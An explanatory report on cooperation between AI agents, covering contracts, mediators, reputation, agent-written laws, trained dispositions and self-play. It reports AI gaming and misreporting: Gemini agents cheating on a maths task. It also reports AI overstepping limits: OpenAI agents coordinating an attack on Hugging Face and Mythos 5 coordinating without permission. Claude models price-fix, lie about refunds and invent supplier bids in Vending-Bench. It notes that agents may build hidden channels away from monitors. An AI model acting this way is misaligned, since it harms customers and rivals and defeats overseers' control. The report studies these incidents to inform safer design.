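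Language models can read and write code, so researchers have begun to test them in these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner saw deceptive strategies emerge as well as cooperative ones. A short program written by a model is much easier to inspect than the model itself, whose decisions come from billions of parameters. To use this device, an agent would therefore have to hand its decision to a program and prove that this program will be the one that runs.

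### Comparing the devices

*CoopEval* compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation, using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs used above.
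- In a public goods game, each of three players kept a point or put it in a pot, which grew by half before the players split it equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers chose prices from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the cheaper seller earned its own price plus 2, and the other earned that same price minus 2.
- In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

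Every combination of models played three times. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of another round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, the players changed partners each round and saw the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. For contracts and mediators, each model proposed a design, and the players voted on which to use.

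The table shows average payoffs, with the payoffs for universal defection and full cooperation in brackets. On the overall score, universal defection is 0% and full cooperation is 100%.

| | Prisoner's dilemma (1–2) | Public goods (1–1.5) | Traveller's dilemma (2–5) | Trust (4–10) | Overall | Overall after selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No device | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 7% | 2% |
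| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 80% | 100% |

In the first two games, each cooperative move adds the same amount to the total payoff, so cooperation rates can be calculated from the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, models cooperated 84% of the time with contracts, 83% with mediators, 77% with repetition and about 40% with reputation. In the three-player public goods game, they cooperated 88% of the time with contracts, but only 47% with mediators and 33% with repetition.

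Repetition beat contracts only in the trust game. In that game, if the first player invests, the two players receive 20 points in total whether or not the second player shares. A high average therefore shows that models invested, but not that their partners treated them fairly.

### Why contracts and mediators did best

Under a good contract, a player doesn't need to predict what the others will do, because cooperating is the better choice in any case. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. The group also needed only one good proposal, since players who had written poor ones could still vote for it.

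Under the plan described above, the mediator cooperates only if every player delegates to it. If each player independently delegates 80% of the time, all of them will delegate in 64% of two-player games but only 51% of three-player games. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

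Repetition supported cooperation less well when partners varied, because models did little to reward a good record. Under the reputation mechanism, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. *CoopEval* also suggests that a few defectors may harm everyone's interactions when partners change, because other players have to judge who was at fault in each dispute.

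The models didn't seem to give much weight to future rounds either. With the simpler record, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 54% to 32%, whereas the reciprocity threshold derived earlier implies that it should have risen. *CoopEval* proves that all these devices can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but a designer can learn little from such a proof about how often language models will reach it.

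The last column of the table shows the results of a simulation in which users gradually switched to models that earned more. Without a device, the switching drove out GPT-4o, the model that cooperated most, and payoffs fell. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that used the device badly earned the least and lost users, which left models that cooperated with one another. This supports the idea that capable selfish agents will cooperate under suitable rules. But no model learned during the simulation, and *CoopEval* didn't run it for reputation, where cooperation was weakest.

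Contracts also moved points between players. In the public goods game, the group reached 88% cooperation with contracts, but Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than it would have earned under full cooperation. These figures varied a lot between runs, and Claude generally did better after selection had removed the occasional defectors.

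### When nobody guarantees the contract

In *CoopEval* and in the work by Christoffersen and colleagues, the software transfers the points, so no agent can refuse to pay. Elsewhere, somebody has to notice the breach and collect the payment. Suppose the contract requires a payment *t* from a defector, and the enforcer collects it from a share *e* of defectors. The enforcer also wrongly collects it from a share *w* of cooperators. Cooperating is then the better choice only if

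t(e − w) > 1

With a payment of 1.5 and no wrongful penalties, the enforcer has to catch more than two thirds of defections to deter them. An enforcer that catches 90% of defections but also penalises 30% of cooperators fails to deter defection, because defecting raises the expected penalty by only 1.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.9, which is below the required 1. Raising the payment to 2 would restore the incentive to cooperate, but cooperators would lose more each time they were wrongly penalised.

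Agents can also try to enforce agreements themselves. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied this in Diplomacy, the seven-player game that Cicero played. Before each turn, pairs of agents could make agreements about their next moves. When the agreements were binding, agents that could agree not to attack each other won 56% more often than agents that couldn't communicate. Agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.5 times as often.

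The researchers then let some agents break their agreements. Even simple deviators won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements. To counter this, the researchers built agents that retaliated against any agent that broke an agreement with them. When most agents retaliated, simple deviators won less often than agents that kept their agreements.

Retaliation didn't solve the problem completely. When the researchers optimised a deviator to play against these agents, it broke agreements very rarely but still had a slight advantage. Punishing also hurt the agents that did it, and a population of punishers was not fully stable under learning. An agent that leaves punishment to others avoids this harm and still gets much of the benefit of honest partners. If enough agents do the same, breaking agreements becomes profitable again. Punishment can also hurt the whole group,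 as it may have in the shared-fund experiment described earlier.

### Agents that write their own laws

If a group pools resources for enforcement, no single agent has to bear the burden of punishing. Rehm tested a version of this in the fishing game described earlier, in which agents can starve. Agents in some groups could only talk, while agents in others could also propose laws written as short computer programs. A checker ran each proposed law on a copy of the game and showed the voters what the law would do. Laws that won a majority then ran automatically every round. They could limit catches, fine agents, redistribute savings or expel a member.

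The table shows how often groups lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, with 40 groups in each cell.

| Fish supply | Talk only | Talk and laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough for five | 5% | 5% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, although the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. They had almost no effect when fish were scarce. In the smallest lake, the sustainable catch eventually fell to 28 units a round. Each agent needed 7, so the lake could feed only four of the five agents.

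The agents often proposed expelling someone but seldom agreed to it. Across all three lakes, 1.6% of the expulsion proposals that named a target passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches. At the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 expulsion proposals that named targets would have removed at least two agents, and only one of those 91 passed.

Rehm then gave voters different versions of the same expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would leave immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen in a later round. Most voters described the delayed expulsion in their own words, so they hadn't overlooked it. When the preview described an immediate expulsion without naming the agent, 15% of voters approved, so leaving out the name made much less difference than delaying the expulsion.

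The wording around a vote mattered even more. In a separate test with the smallest lake, agents accepted their own expulsion 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, but 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore influence the outcome more than the voters, even if every agent has one vote and can read the law.

With the smallest lake, letting the agents reason at greater length raised the success rate to 27.5%, or 11 groups out of 40, and all 11 succeeded by expelling members. Giving each group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised the rate to the same level, but ten of those 11 successful groups kept all five agents. Both outcomes count equally as successes, because an expelled agent is counted as neither starved nor lost. Letting a single agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate only to 15%, so majority voting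 wasn't the only obstacle.

### Agents that reported cheating

Rehm's laws ran automatically, but many rules depend on someone reporting a violation. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to get credit without solving the problems, and the method spread in 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported it.

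The agents had a message board, a shared library and private messages. According to *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* in The Indian Express, agents that objected used these to check suspicious proofs, warn others, file complaints and propose fixes, and some boycotted the task. No human prompted them to do this during the experiment.

The reports didn't stop the cheating, however. The objectors outnumbered the cheaters, but Pplware's *IA da Google aprendeu a fazer batota ao resolver problemas matemáticos* explains that the rules gave them no power to penalise anyone or remove false results, and that nobody was monitoring their complaints continuously. Some agents started cheating after they saw how quickly the cheaters were advancing.

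DeepMind published this as a case study, so it can't show how often such agents would object. The agents also had an explicit rule to point to, whereas agents in an ordinary social dilemma may disagree about whether anyone has done wrong. But the result suggests that some language-model agents will report misconduct without a promised reward.

The DeepMind researchers recommend graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated violations, and rules that the agents help to choose. Both ideas appear in Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources. Rehm's experiment suggests a limit to letting agents help choose the rules, since they may vote down a rule that would hurt them even when the group needs it. The researchers also advise against removing agents' official channels, because agents may then create hidden ones that nobody monitors. In this experiment,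 agents used the official channels to spread both the cheating method and the warnings about it.

### Those who don't sign

An agent may also prefer to stay outside an agreement. In *CoopEval*'s public goods game, each player gets 1.5 points if all three contribute. If two players sign a contract to contribute and the third stays out, the outsider gets 2 points, more than it would get by joining. The signers get 1 point each, the same as if no one contributed.

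If some agents refuse a contract and the others go ahead with it, those that refused can benefit from the others' restraint. *CoopEval* and Christoffersen et al. avoid this problem by cancelling the contract unless everyone accepts it. That works in a group of three, but in a large market a single refusal could block an agreement that everyone else wants.

Agreements can also harm outsiders who never get the chance to sign them. Diplomacy is ultimately competitive, so the agents that could make agreements won more often at the expense of those that couldn't. The proof about contracts also includes only the rewards of agents in the game. A contract between two petrol stations to keep prices high could be optimal by that standard, however much it cost drivers.

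### Building agreements that hold

Developers who control the platform can have it make payments automatically, as in the contract experiments. Agents then don't have to give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, but this works only if the platform can reliably identify who broke the agreement. Before deployment, developers should measure how often it misses violations and how often it penalises innocent agents. Their tests should also include the weakest models they expect to take part, since a mediator can fail if even one agent doesn't delegate to it.

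A contract also needs a rule for dividing the gains. Kramár's agents used the *Nash bargaining solution*, which is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players have 4 points to divide, and each would get 1 without a deal. If A receives *x*, the product is (x − 1)(3 − x), which is largest when *x* is 2, so the clause that gives A 3 points and B only 1 would not be chosen.

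If agents can report violations, a person or system has to read the reports and be able to act on them quickly. In a case like DeepMind's, that reviewer could suspend credit for disputed results until someone had checked them. The reporting agents shouldn't be able to impose serious penalties by themselves, because an agent could then gain by falsely accusing a competitor.

Groups that may face scarcity should build a reserve while resources are plentiful, because a reserve let most of the successful groups in Rehm's experiment keep all their members. If agents vote on rules that could exclude a member, developers should test several wordings of the ballot and show who would lose, even if that loss would come later.

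## Cooperative dispositions produced by training

Training can change an agent's preferences so that it cooperates even when nobody could catch or punish it for defecting, whereas contracts, mediators and sanctions change only its payoffs. The direct way to do this with reinforcement-learning agents is to make each agent's reward depend on the others' rewards.

### Rewards that count the other agents

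The simplest version rewards every agent with the group's total, as the shared reward in *SocialJax* did. But this gives all the agents the same goal, which rival companies would be unlikely to accept for their agents.

Edward Hughes and colleagues tried a milder preference in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). They took a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had used to explain why people care about fairness:

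Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is agent *i*'s reward, N is the number of agents, and both sums run over all the other agents *j*. Only agents that earn more than *i* add to the first sum, and α sets how much *i* dislikes being behind, which one could call envy. Only agents that earn less add to the second, and β sets how much *i* dislikes being ahead, which one could call guilt. Dividing by N − 1 turns each sum into an average.

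Agents on a grid seldom pick apples at the same moment, so comparing their rewards at each step would give them little information. Hughes and colleagues instead had them compare running totals in which older rewards count less.

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, guilt lowers the value of defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 3 − 3β. Cooperating with a cooperator still earns 2, so it becomes the better choice once β is above one third. Against a defector, defecting is still better, since it earns 1 and cooperating earns −3α. The dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which each player should cooperate only if it is confident enough that the other will. With β at 0.5 and no envy (α = 0), a player needs to be at least 67% confident of this. Envy makes cooperation harder here, since the threshold rises to 83% when α is also 0.5.

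Envy had a different effect in Cleanup and Harvest, five-player grid games that Hughes's team introduced and *SocialJax* later rebuilt. In Cleanup, guilt raised the group's returns because an agent that ate apples while others cleaned lost reward at once and didn't have to discover the distant effect of a dirty river. In Harvest, envy helped more because agents that fell behind had a reason to punish those stripping the trees. A minority of envious agents could improve the outcome for the whole group.

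Natasha Jaques and colleagues rewarded something else in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agents got a bonus for changing what others did:

cᵢ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aᵢ) ‖ p(aⱼ) ]

The term p(aⱼ | aᵢ) is the probability of each action by agent *j* given what *i* actually did, and p(aⱼ) averages that probability over everything *i* might have done in the same situation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If *j* would go to the river half the time on average, but 90% of the time after *i*'s action, the bonus is about 0.37.

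Groups with this bonus earned more in Cleanup and Harvest than groups without it, partly because some agents learned to use their movements as signals. But the bonus doesn't depend on whether the influence helps anyone, so an agent could also get it by making threats. If *i*'s action cut *j*'s chance of going to the river from 50% to 10%, the bonus would again be 0.37.

Later work varied how much agents valued each other's rewards, let agents give rewards away, or used contracts and opponent shaping. In all of these methods, a designer has to specify the preference or the learning rule. A language model's tendencies come from its training text and from further training done mostly for other purposes, so researchers have to discover them by experiment.

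### How often language models cooperate

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest survey so far. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games about contributing to a common fund, measured cooperation. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this at the start.

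Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The table shows six of the models, with rates taken over all ten cooperation games.

| Model | Average | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
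| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The last column is the best evidence about disposition. In earlier rounds, a selfish agent may cooperate to keep its partner cooperating, but in the last round it gains nothing from this. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, as a player would if it cooperated only for the sake of later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate hardly changed between the two rounds. Affonso interprets this as the model valuing cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that Claude may not have applied backward induction. A habit of copying the partner's last move would produce the same figures.

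The models differed much less in skill. Their coordination scores all fell between 0.62 and 0.85, including that of GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated. This counts against the expectation that strategically competent models will also be cooperative.

Differences between developers are harder to interpret. The six Anthropic models averaged 55%, the six from Google 32% and the eight from OpenAI 28%, but OpenAI's ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. The survey's models also faced different opponents. The nine most advanced played only against scripted strategies, usually once per combination, while the other 16 played one another as well. Those nine included four of Anthropic's six models, three of OpenAI's eight and two of Google's six.

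Differences in how their partners played probably explain a good deal of the gap in cooperation between Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku's. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of partner moves and responded at its own measured rates, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%, which closes nearly half of the gap. This calculation may overcorrect, because many scripted strategies retaliate, so Haiku's own defections caused some of the difference in its partners' moves.

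Comparisons between generations are more reliable when both models took the same tests. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8%. Neither company has a steady trend across its whole range. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. A company that upgrades its purchasing agent can't assume that the new version will treat suppliers as the old one did.

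### Why the one-shot results look so different

*CoopEval* found that, without any mechanism to support cooperation, recent models defected in every dilemma, most often 100% of the time. The one exception, the older GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, but contributed to the common fund only about 20% of the time. Apart from Gemini in a few responses, no model mentioned trust or the group's welfare in its reasoning.

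The contradiction can't come from the choice of models, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash took part in both studies and averaged 69% and 57% in Affonso's. The studies differed in at least three other ways:

- *The prompt.* *CoopEval* told each model that its objective was to maximise its total points. Affonso gave the rules and the history and asked for a choice, with no goal.
- *The game.* *CoopEval*'s baseline had a single round. Affonso's games were repeated, so a selfish model could have reasons to cooperate in all but the last round.
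- *The scoring.* Affonso averaged over ten games and many partners, including scripts that always cooperate. One of the games was about whether to visit a crowded bar, which is hardly a test of cooperation.

Repetition may explain most of the difference for Gemini. Its cooperation collapsed in the last round, which is the most like a one-shot game, and cooperation was much higher in *CoopEval*'s own repeated games. Repetition doesn't fully explain the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still cooperated 32% of the time in the last round. For that model, the instruction to maximise points probably mattered as well. Nobody has yet tested this by removing only that instruction.

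### Paying when nothing is at stake

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) came close to running that test in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a different game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

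If everyone pays an equal share of 20, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. Paying therefore leaves the group better off only when *p* is above one half. When *p* is zero, paying only reduces what a player keeps.

In games among six copies of the same model, four of the five models paid about 20 units at every risk level from 10% to 100%. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk. The original prompt hinted at equal shares and said that the group "must" reach the target. The researchers replaced the moral language with neutral wording, and most models still paid at zero risk. They then added a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered to it. The table shows the average number of units paid.

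| Model | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating a selfish goal nearly eliminated the useless payments by Claude and Gemini, which supports the idea that *CoopEval*'s instruction suppressed cooperation. However, these models still didn't maximize their expected payoff. At a risk of 10%, they paid about 20 units, which left each player with 20, whereas paying nothing would have left each with 36 on average. Strong risk aversion could explain that choice, but not paying when there is no risk.

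When the researchers asked separately which strategy would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they kept paying the same amount in the game.

Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a default. Paying into the pool at zero risk isn't cooperation, because no one in the group benefits. A model that pays 20 units at a risk of 90% looks like a good partner, but if it would pay the same amount at any risk, the payment is little evidence of whether it cares what happens to the group. The study covered one game, played ten times per condition, and mostly small, inexpensive models, so it can't show how common such defaults are. But it gives a reason to doubt the friendlier reading of Claude's last-round cooperation.

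### Does reasoning lower cooperation?

Two studies from 2025 suggested that training models to reason makes them less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of models play a public goods game in which they could choose whether to join an institution that allowed punishment. Some conventional models sustained high cooperation, while OpenAI's o1 reasoning models struggled to. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in six games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and punished free riders less, and groups with more of them earned less in repeated games.

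Reasoning models differ from other models in much of their training, so comparing the two types can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Li and Shirado also prompted one conventional model, GPT-4o, to reason step by step, and it cooperated less. This is better evidence that reasoning itself reduced cooperation.

Newer results don't repeat the pattern. In Affonso's survey, turning on extended reasoning changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate from 39.8% to 39.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5% to 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its conventional model V3. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash defected in the one-shot games with reasoning on or off. *CoopEval* speculates that developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced, which would make even a model that answers immediately behave as if it had reasoned first.

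Reasoning helps a model find the action that best serves its goal. If the goal is selfish and the dilemma is one-shot, that action is defection. With a different goal, or in a repeated game, the same ability could favour cooperation. The 2025 studies are therefore evidence against the assumption that smarter models will be kinder, but they don't show that reasoning makes models selfish in general.

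### What training regimes may teach

Developers increasingly train models to work with or against other agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers what models might learn from three such regimes. Public information confirms only the first, subagent training, in which a model learns to carry out tasks that an orchestrating agent assigns.

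Subagent training may make agents too deferential to one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in making its agents defer to one another. This is a developer's diagnosis of a real incident rather than the result of a controlled experiment. Anderson also notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated without permission in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and guesses that Anthropic trains its models in a similar way. He expects agents with limited room for messages to develop a terse style that people find hard to monitor, which is plausible but untested here.

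The second regime would reward each agent according to its contribution to a joint task. Anderson predicts that agents would then free-ride, claim credit they hadn't earned and hide their work from one another. For example, suppose two agents produce 6 and 4 units and split a fixed reward in proportion to their output, so the first gets 60%. If the first agent shared a useful tool and the second's output rose to 6, the team would produce 12 units instead of 10, but the first agent's share would fall to 50%. Training would therefore teach the first agent not to share the tool. No experiment has yet shown a language model learning this from such a scheme.

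There is more evidence about the third regime, competitive business simulations, and much of it comes from Vending-Bench Arena. In this test by the company Andon Labs, several models each run a vending machine at the same location and compete for customers. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly, lied about paying refunds, and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

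According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, so Anderson slightly overstates the improvement when he writes that the behaviour disappeared.

The improvement also didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In the Arena, against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the later Opus 5 set a profit record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.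 It is unclear whether Anthropic had restored the omitted training for either model.

These reports show that models from one developer behaved very differently in the same kind of simulation, and that one improvement followed a deliberate change in training. That change may not be the only cause, because successive models differ in many ways. Opus 4.8 also performed worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem, since Opus 4.8 at its highest setting used about five times as many reasoning tokens and had to compress its memory more than twice as often. The drop is therefore not good evidence that honesty hurt performance.

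A general safety assessment may not reveal such differences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It rates Mythos 5's overall behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, which had largely given up the deceptive tactics. Anderson observes that Vending-Bench Arena is almost the only multi-agent test in developers' system cards.

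### Training models to cooperate on purpose

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) can also target cooperation directly. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of moral reward. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. In the game used here, if the other player cooperates, the agent's reward is 4 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the other player defects, the rewards are 3 and 2, so the agent should always cooperate. The other reward penalised the agent for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, but not for defecting against one who had just defected.

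Both rewards changed how the model played, and they could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the new behaviour carried over to other simple games. However, a purely utilitarian agent is easy to exploit, because against a constant defector it gets nothing while the defector gets 3 points in every round.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Dereck Piche and colleagues showed that ordinary reinforcement learning taught initially cooperative language models to defect and exploit others. They then adapted a form of opponent shaping, and models trained with it earned more as a group and resisted greedy partners. This partly fills the gap that Hammond and colleagues saw in 2025, when methods for shaping other learners had hardly been applied to language models.

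The first half of that experiment matters as much as the second, because a model can inherit cooperative habits from human text, which is the hope in *Attractor Basins*, and still lose them once training rewards it for scoring points.

### Goodwill under competition

*CoopEval* argues against relying on cooperative dispositions. Prompts and fine-tuning work only if users or developers choose to apply them, and someone who wants an advantage can leave them out. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns 1 point more than a cooperator in any population. If users move to the models that earn most, they will abandon the cooperative ones, as happened to GPT-4o in the paper's simulation. The paper proposes changing the rules so that even selfish agents cooperate.

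Those who favour training for goodwill can reply that changed rules need someone to enforce them, and many agents will meet where no enforcer exists. *CoopEval* acknowledges that payments are often not viable, for example when an item has sentimental value only to its owner. Reputation and retaliation can't secure cooperation in the last round, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated then more than half the time.

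Competition doesn't always eliminate such agents, either. Huynh and colleagues simulated players copying models that earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, the model that paid least, Qwen3-235B, came to dominate, because members of the same group face the same catastrophe and whoever paid less is always ahead. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the researchers picked models at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, the fair-sharing Gemini model won at risks of 50% and 90%. A larger population changes which models meet, how a strategy spreads and whom agents are compared with, and the simulation doesn't show which of these made the difference. The result also changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the models.

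The critics are right about one-shot dealings in which users select on profit alone. They are less persuasive when they treat goodwill and enforcement as alternatives, because a little of one reduces how much is needed of the other. Take the earlier contract, under which a defector pays the other player 1.5 points. If an agent cares only about its own points, the enforcer has to catch two thirds of defections. Now suppose the agent values each of the other player's points at a quarter of its own. Defecting gains it only half a point on balance, and each payment hurts it less, because the other player benefits. The enforcer then has to catch about 44% of defections:

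1.5 × e × (1 − 0.25) > 1 − 2 × 0.25

A disposition too weak to produce cooperation alone can therefore make imperfect enforcement sufficient.

### Checking a disposition before relying on it

Developers should test cooperation both with and without an instruction to maximise the user's payoff, since many users will give one. They should include a round the model knows is the last, and a version of the game in which cooperating helps nobody. A model that still cooperates in that version is following a habit that could fail or waste resources when the situation changes. These tests are cheap enough to repeat with every new version, and the swings in cooperation between model generations suggest that developers need to do so.

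When a training environment rewards competition or individual credit, developers can look for actions that raise an agent's score by lowering someone else's. They can also train a copy of the model without that environment, which would give better evidence of the environment's effects than comparing successive releases. Anderson warns that adding another model to penalise misconduct may only teach agents to hide it, so it is safer to change a reward that encourages misconduct.

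Tests should also record how the agents treat customers and other outsiders. In a business simulation, an agent may cooperate well with its competitors by fixing prices, which harms customers.

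## Cooperation with copies, strangers and people

An agent can do well in every test its developer runs and still fail with a partner it has never encountered. This can happen even when the two have exactly the same goal, because they may pursue it in incompatible ways. The usual training method for cooperative agents makes this failure likely.

### How self-play creates private conventions

In *self-play*, an agent trains with a copy of itself, and the two change together. Suppose two cooks share a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen. They can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, and either works equally well, but if they walk in different directions, they block each other.

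| | B walks clockwise | B walks anticlockwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A walks clockwise** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A walks anticlockwise** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An untrained agent might walk clockwise 52% of the time. Its partner is a copy, so walking clockwise scores 0.52 on average and walking anticlockwise scores 0.48. Training strengthens the clockwise habit, which raises the average score for walking clockwise, until both copies always walk that way and score 1. A second agent with a different random start might begin at 48% and end up always walking anticlockwise. It also scores 1 with its own copy, but the two agents score 0 when paired with each other.

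If training is equally likely to settle on either direction, two separately trained agents match half the time. A realistic task contains many such arbitrary choices. With five such choices, two agents agree on all of them in only one pairing out of 32, although each plays perfectly with a copy of itself.

Self-play causes fewer problems in zero-sum games because an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points against perfect play and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points, but when its partner makes the same kind of mistake, both players get 1.

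### Cooking with people

Carroll's team studied the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and both get the same reward. Some agents trained by self-play, some in a population of learning agents, and some with a program that imitated people, built from recorded games between human players. The researchers built a second imitation for testing from recordings they had held back.

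The first two kinds of agent did very well when paired with copies of themselves and far worse with the imitation person. They struggled to match even a program that copied human moves. In a study with 60 real people, the agent trained with the imitation person did best overall. It beat both of the others in three of the five kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the rest.

In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there even while the person was filling the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this human flexibility is why the gap between agents was smaller with real people than in simulation. If so, a team can score well even when the person does all the adapting.

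They concluded that agents need to learn about human behaviour. They thought it unlikely that practising with an imitation person helped only because it exposed agents to a wider range of situations.

Evidence for that explanation came from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start.
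2. Keep three versions of each: untrained, half as good as it will become, and fully trained.
3. Freeze all these versions and train a new agent to do well with whichever one it meets.

Partners trained separately develop different conventions, and the unfinished versions have different levels of skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

The table shows how many soups the new agent and its partner delivered on average, depending on which partners it had trained with.

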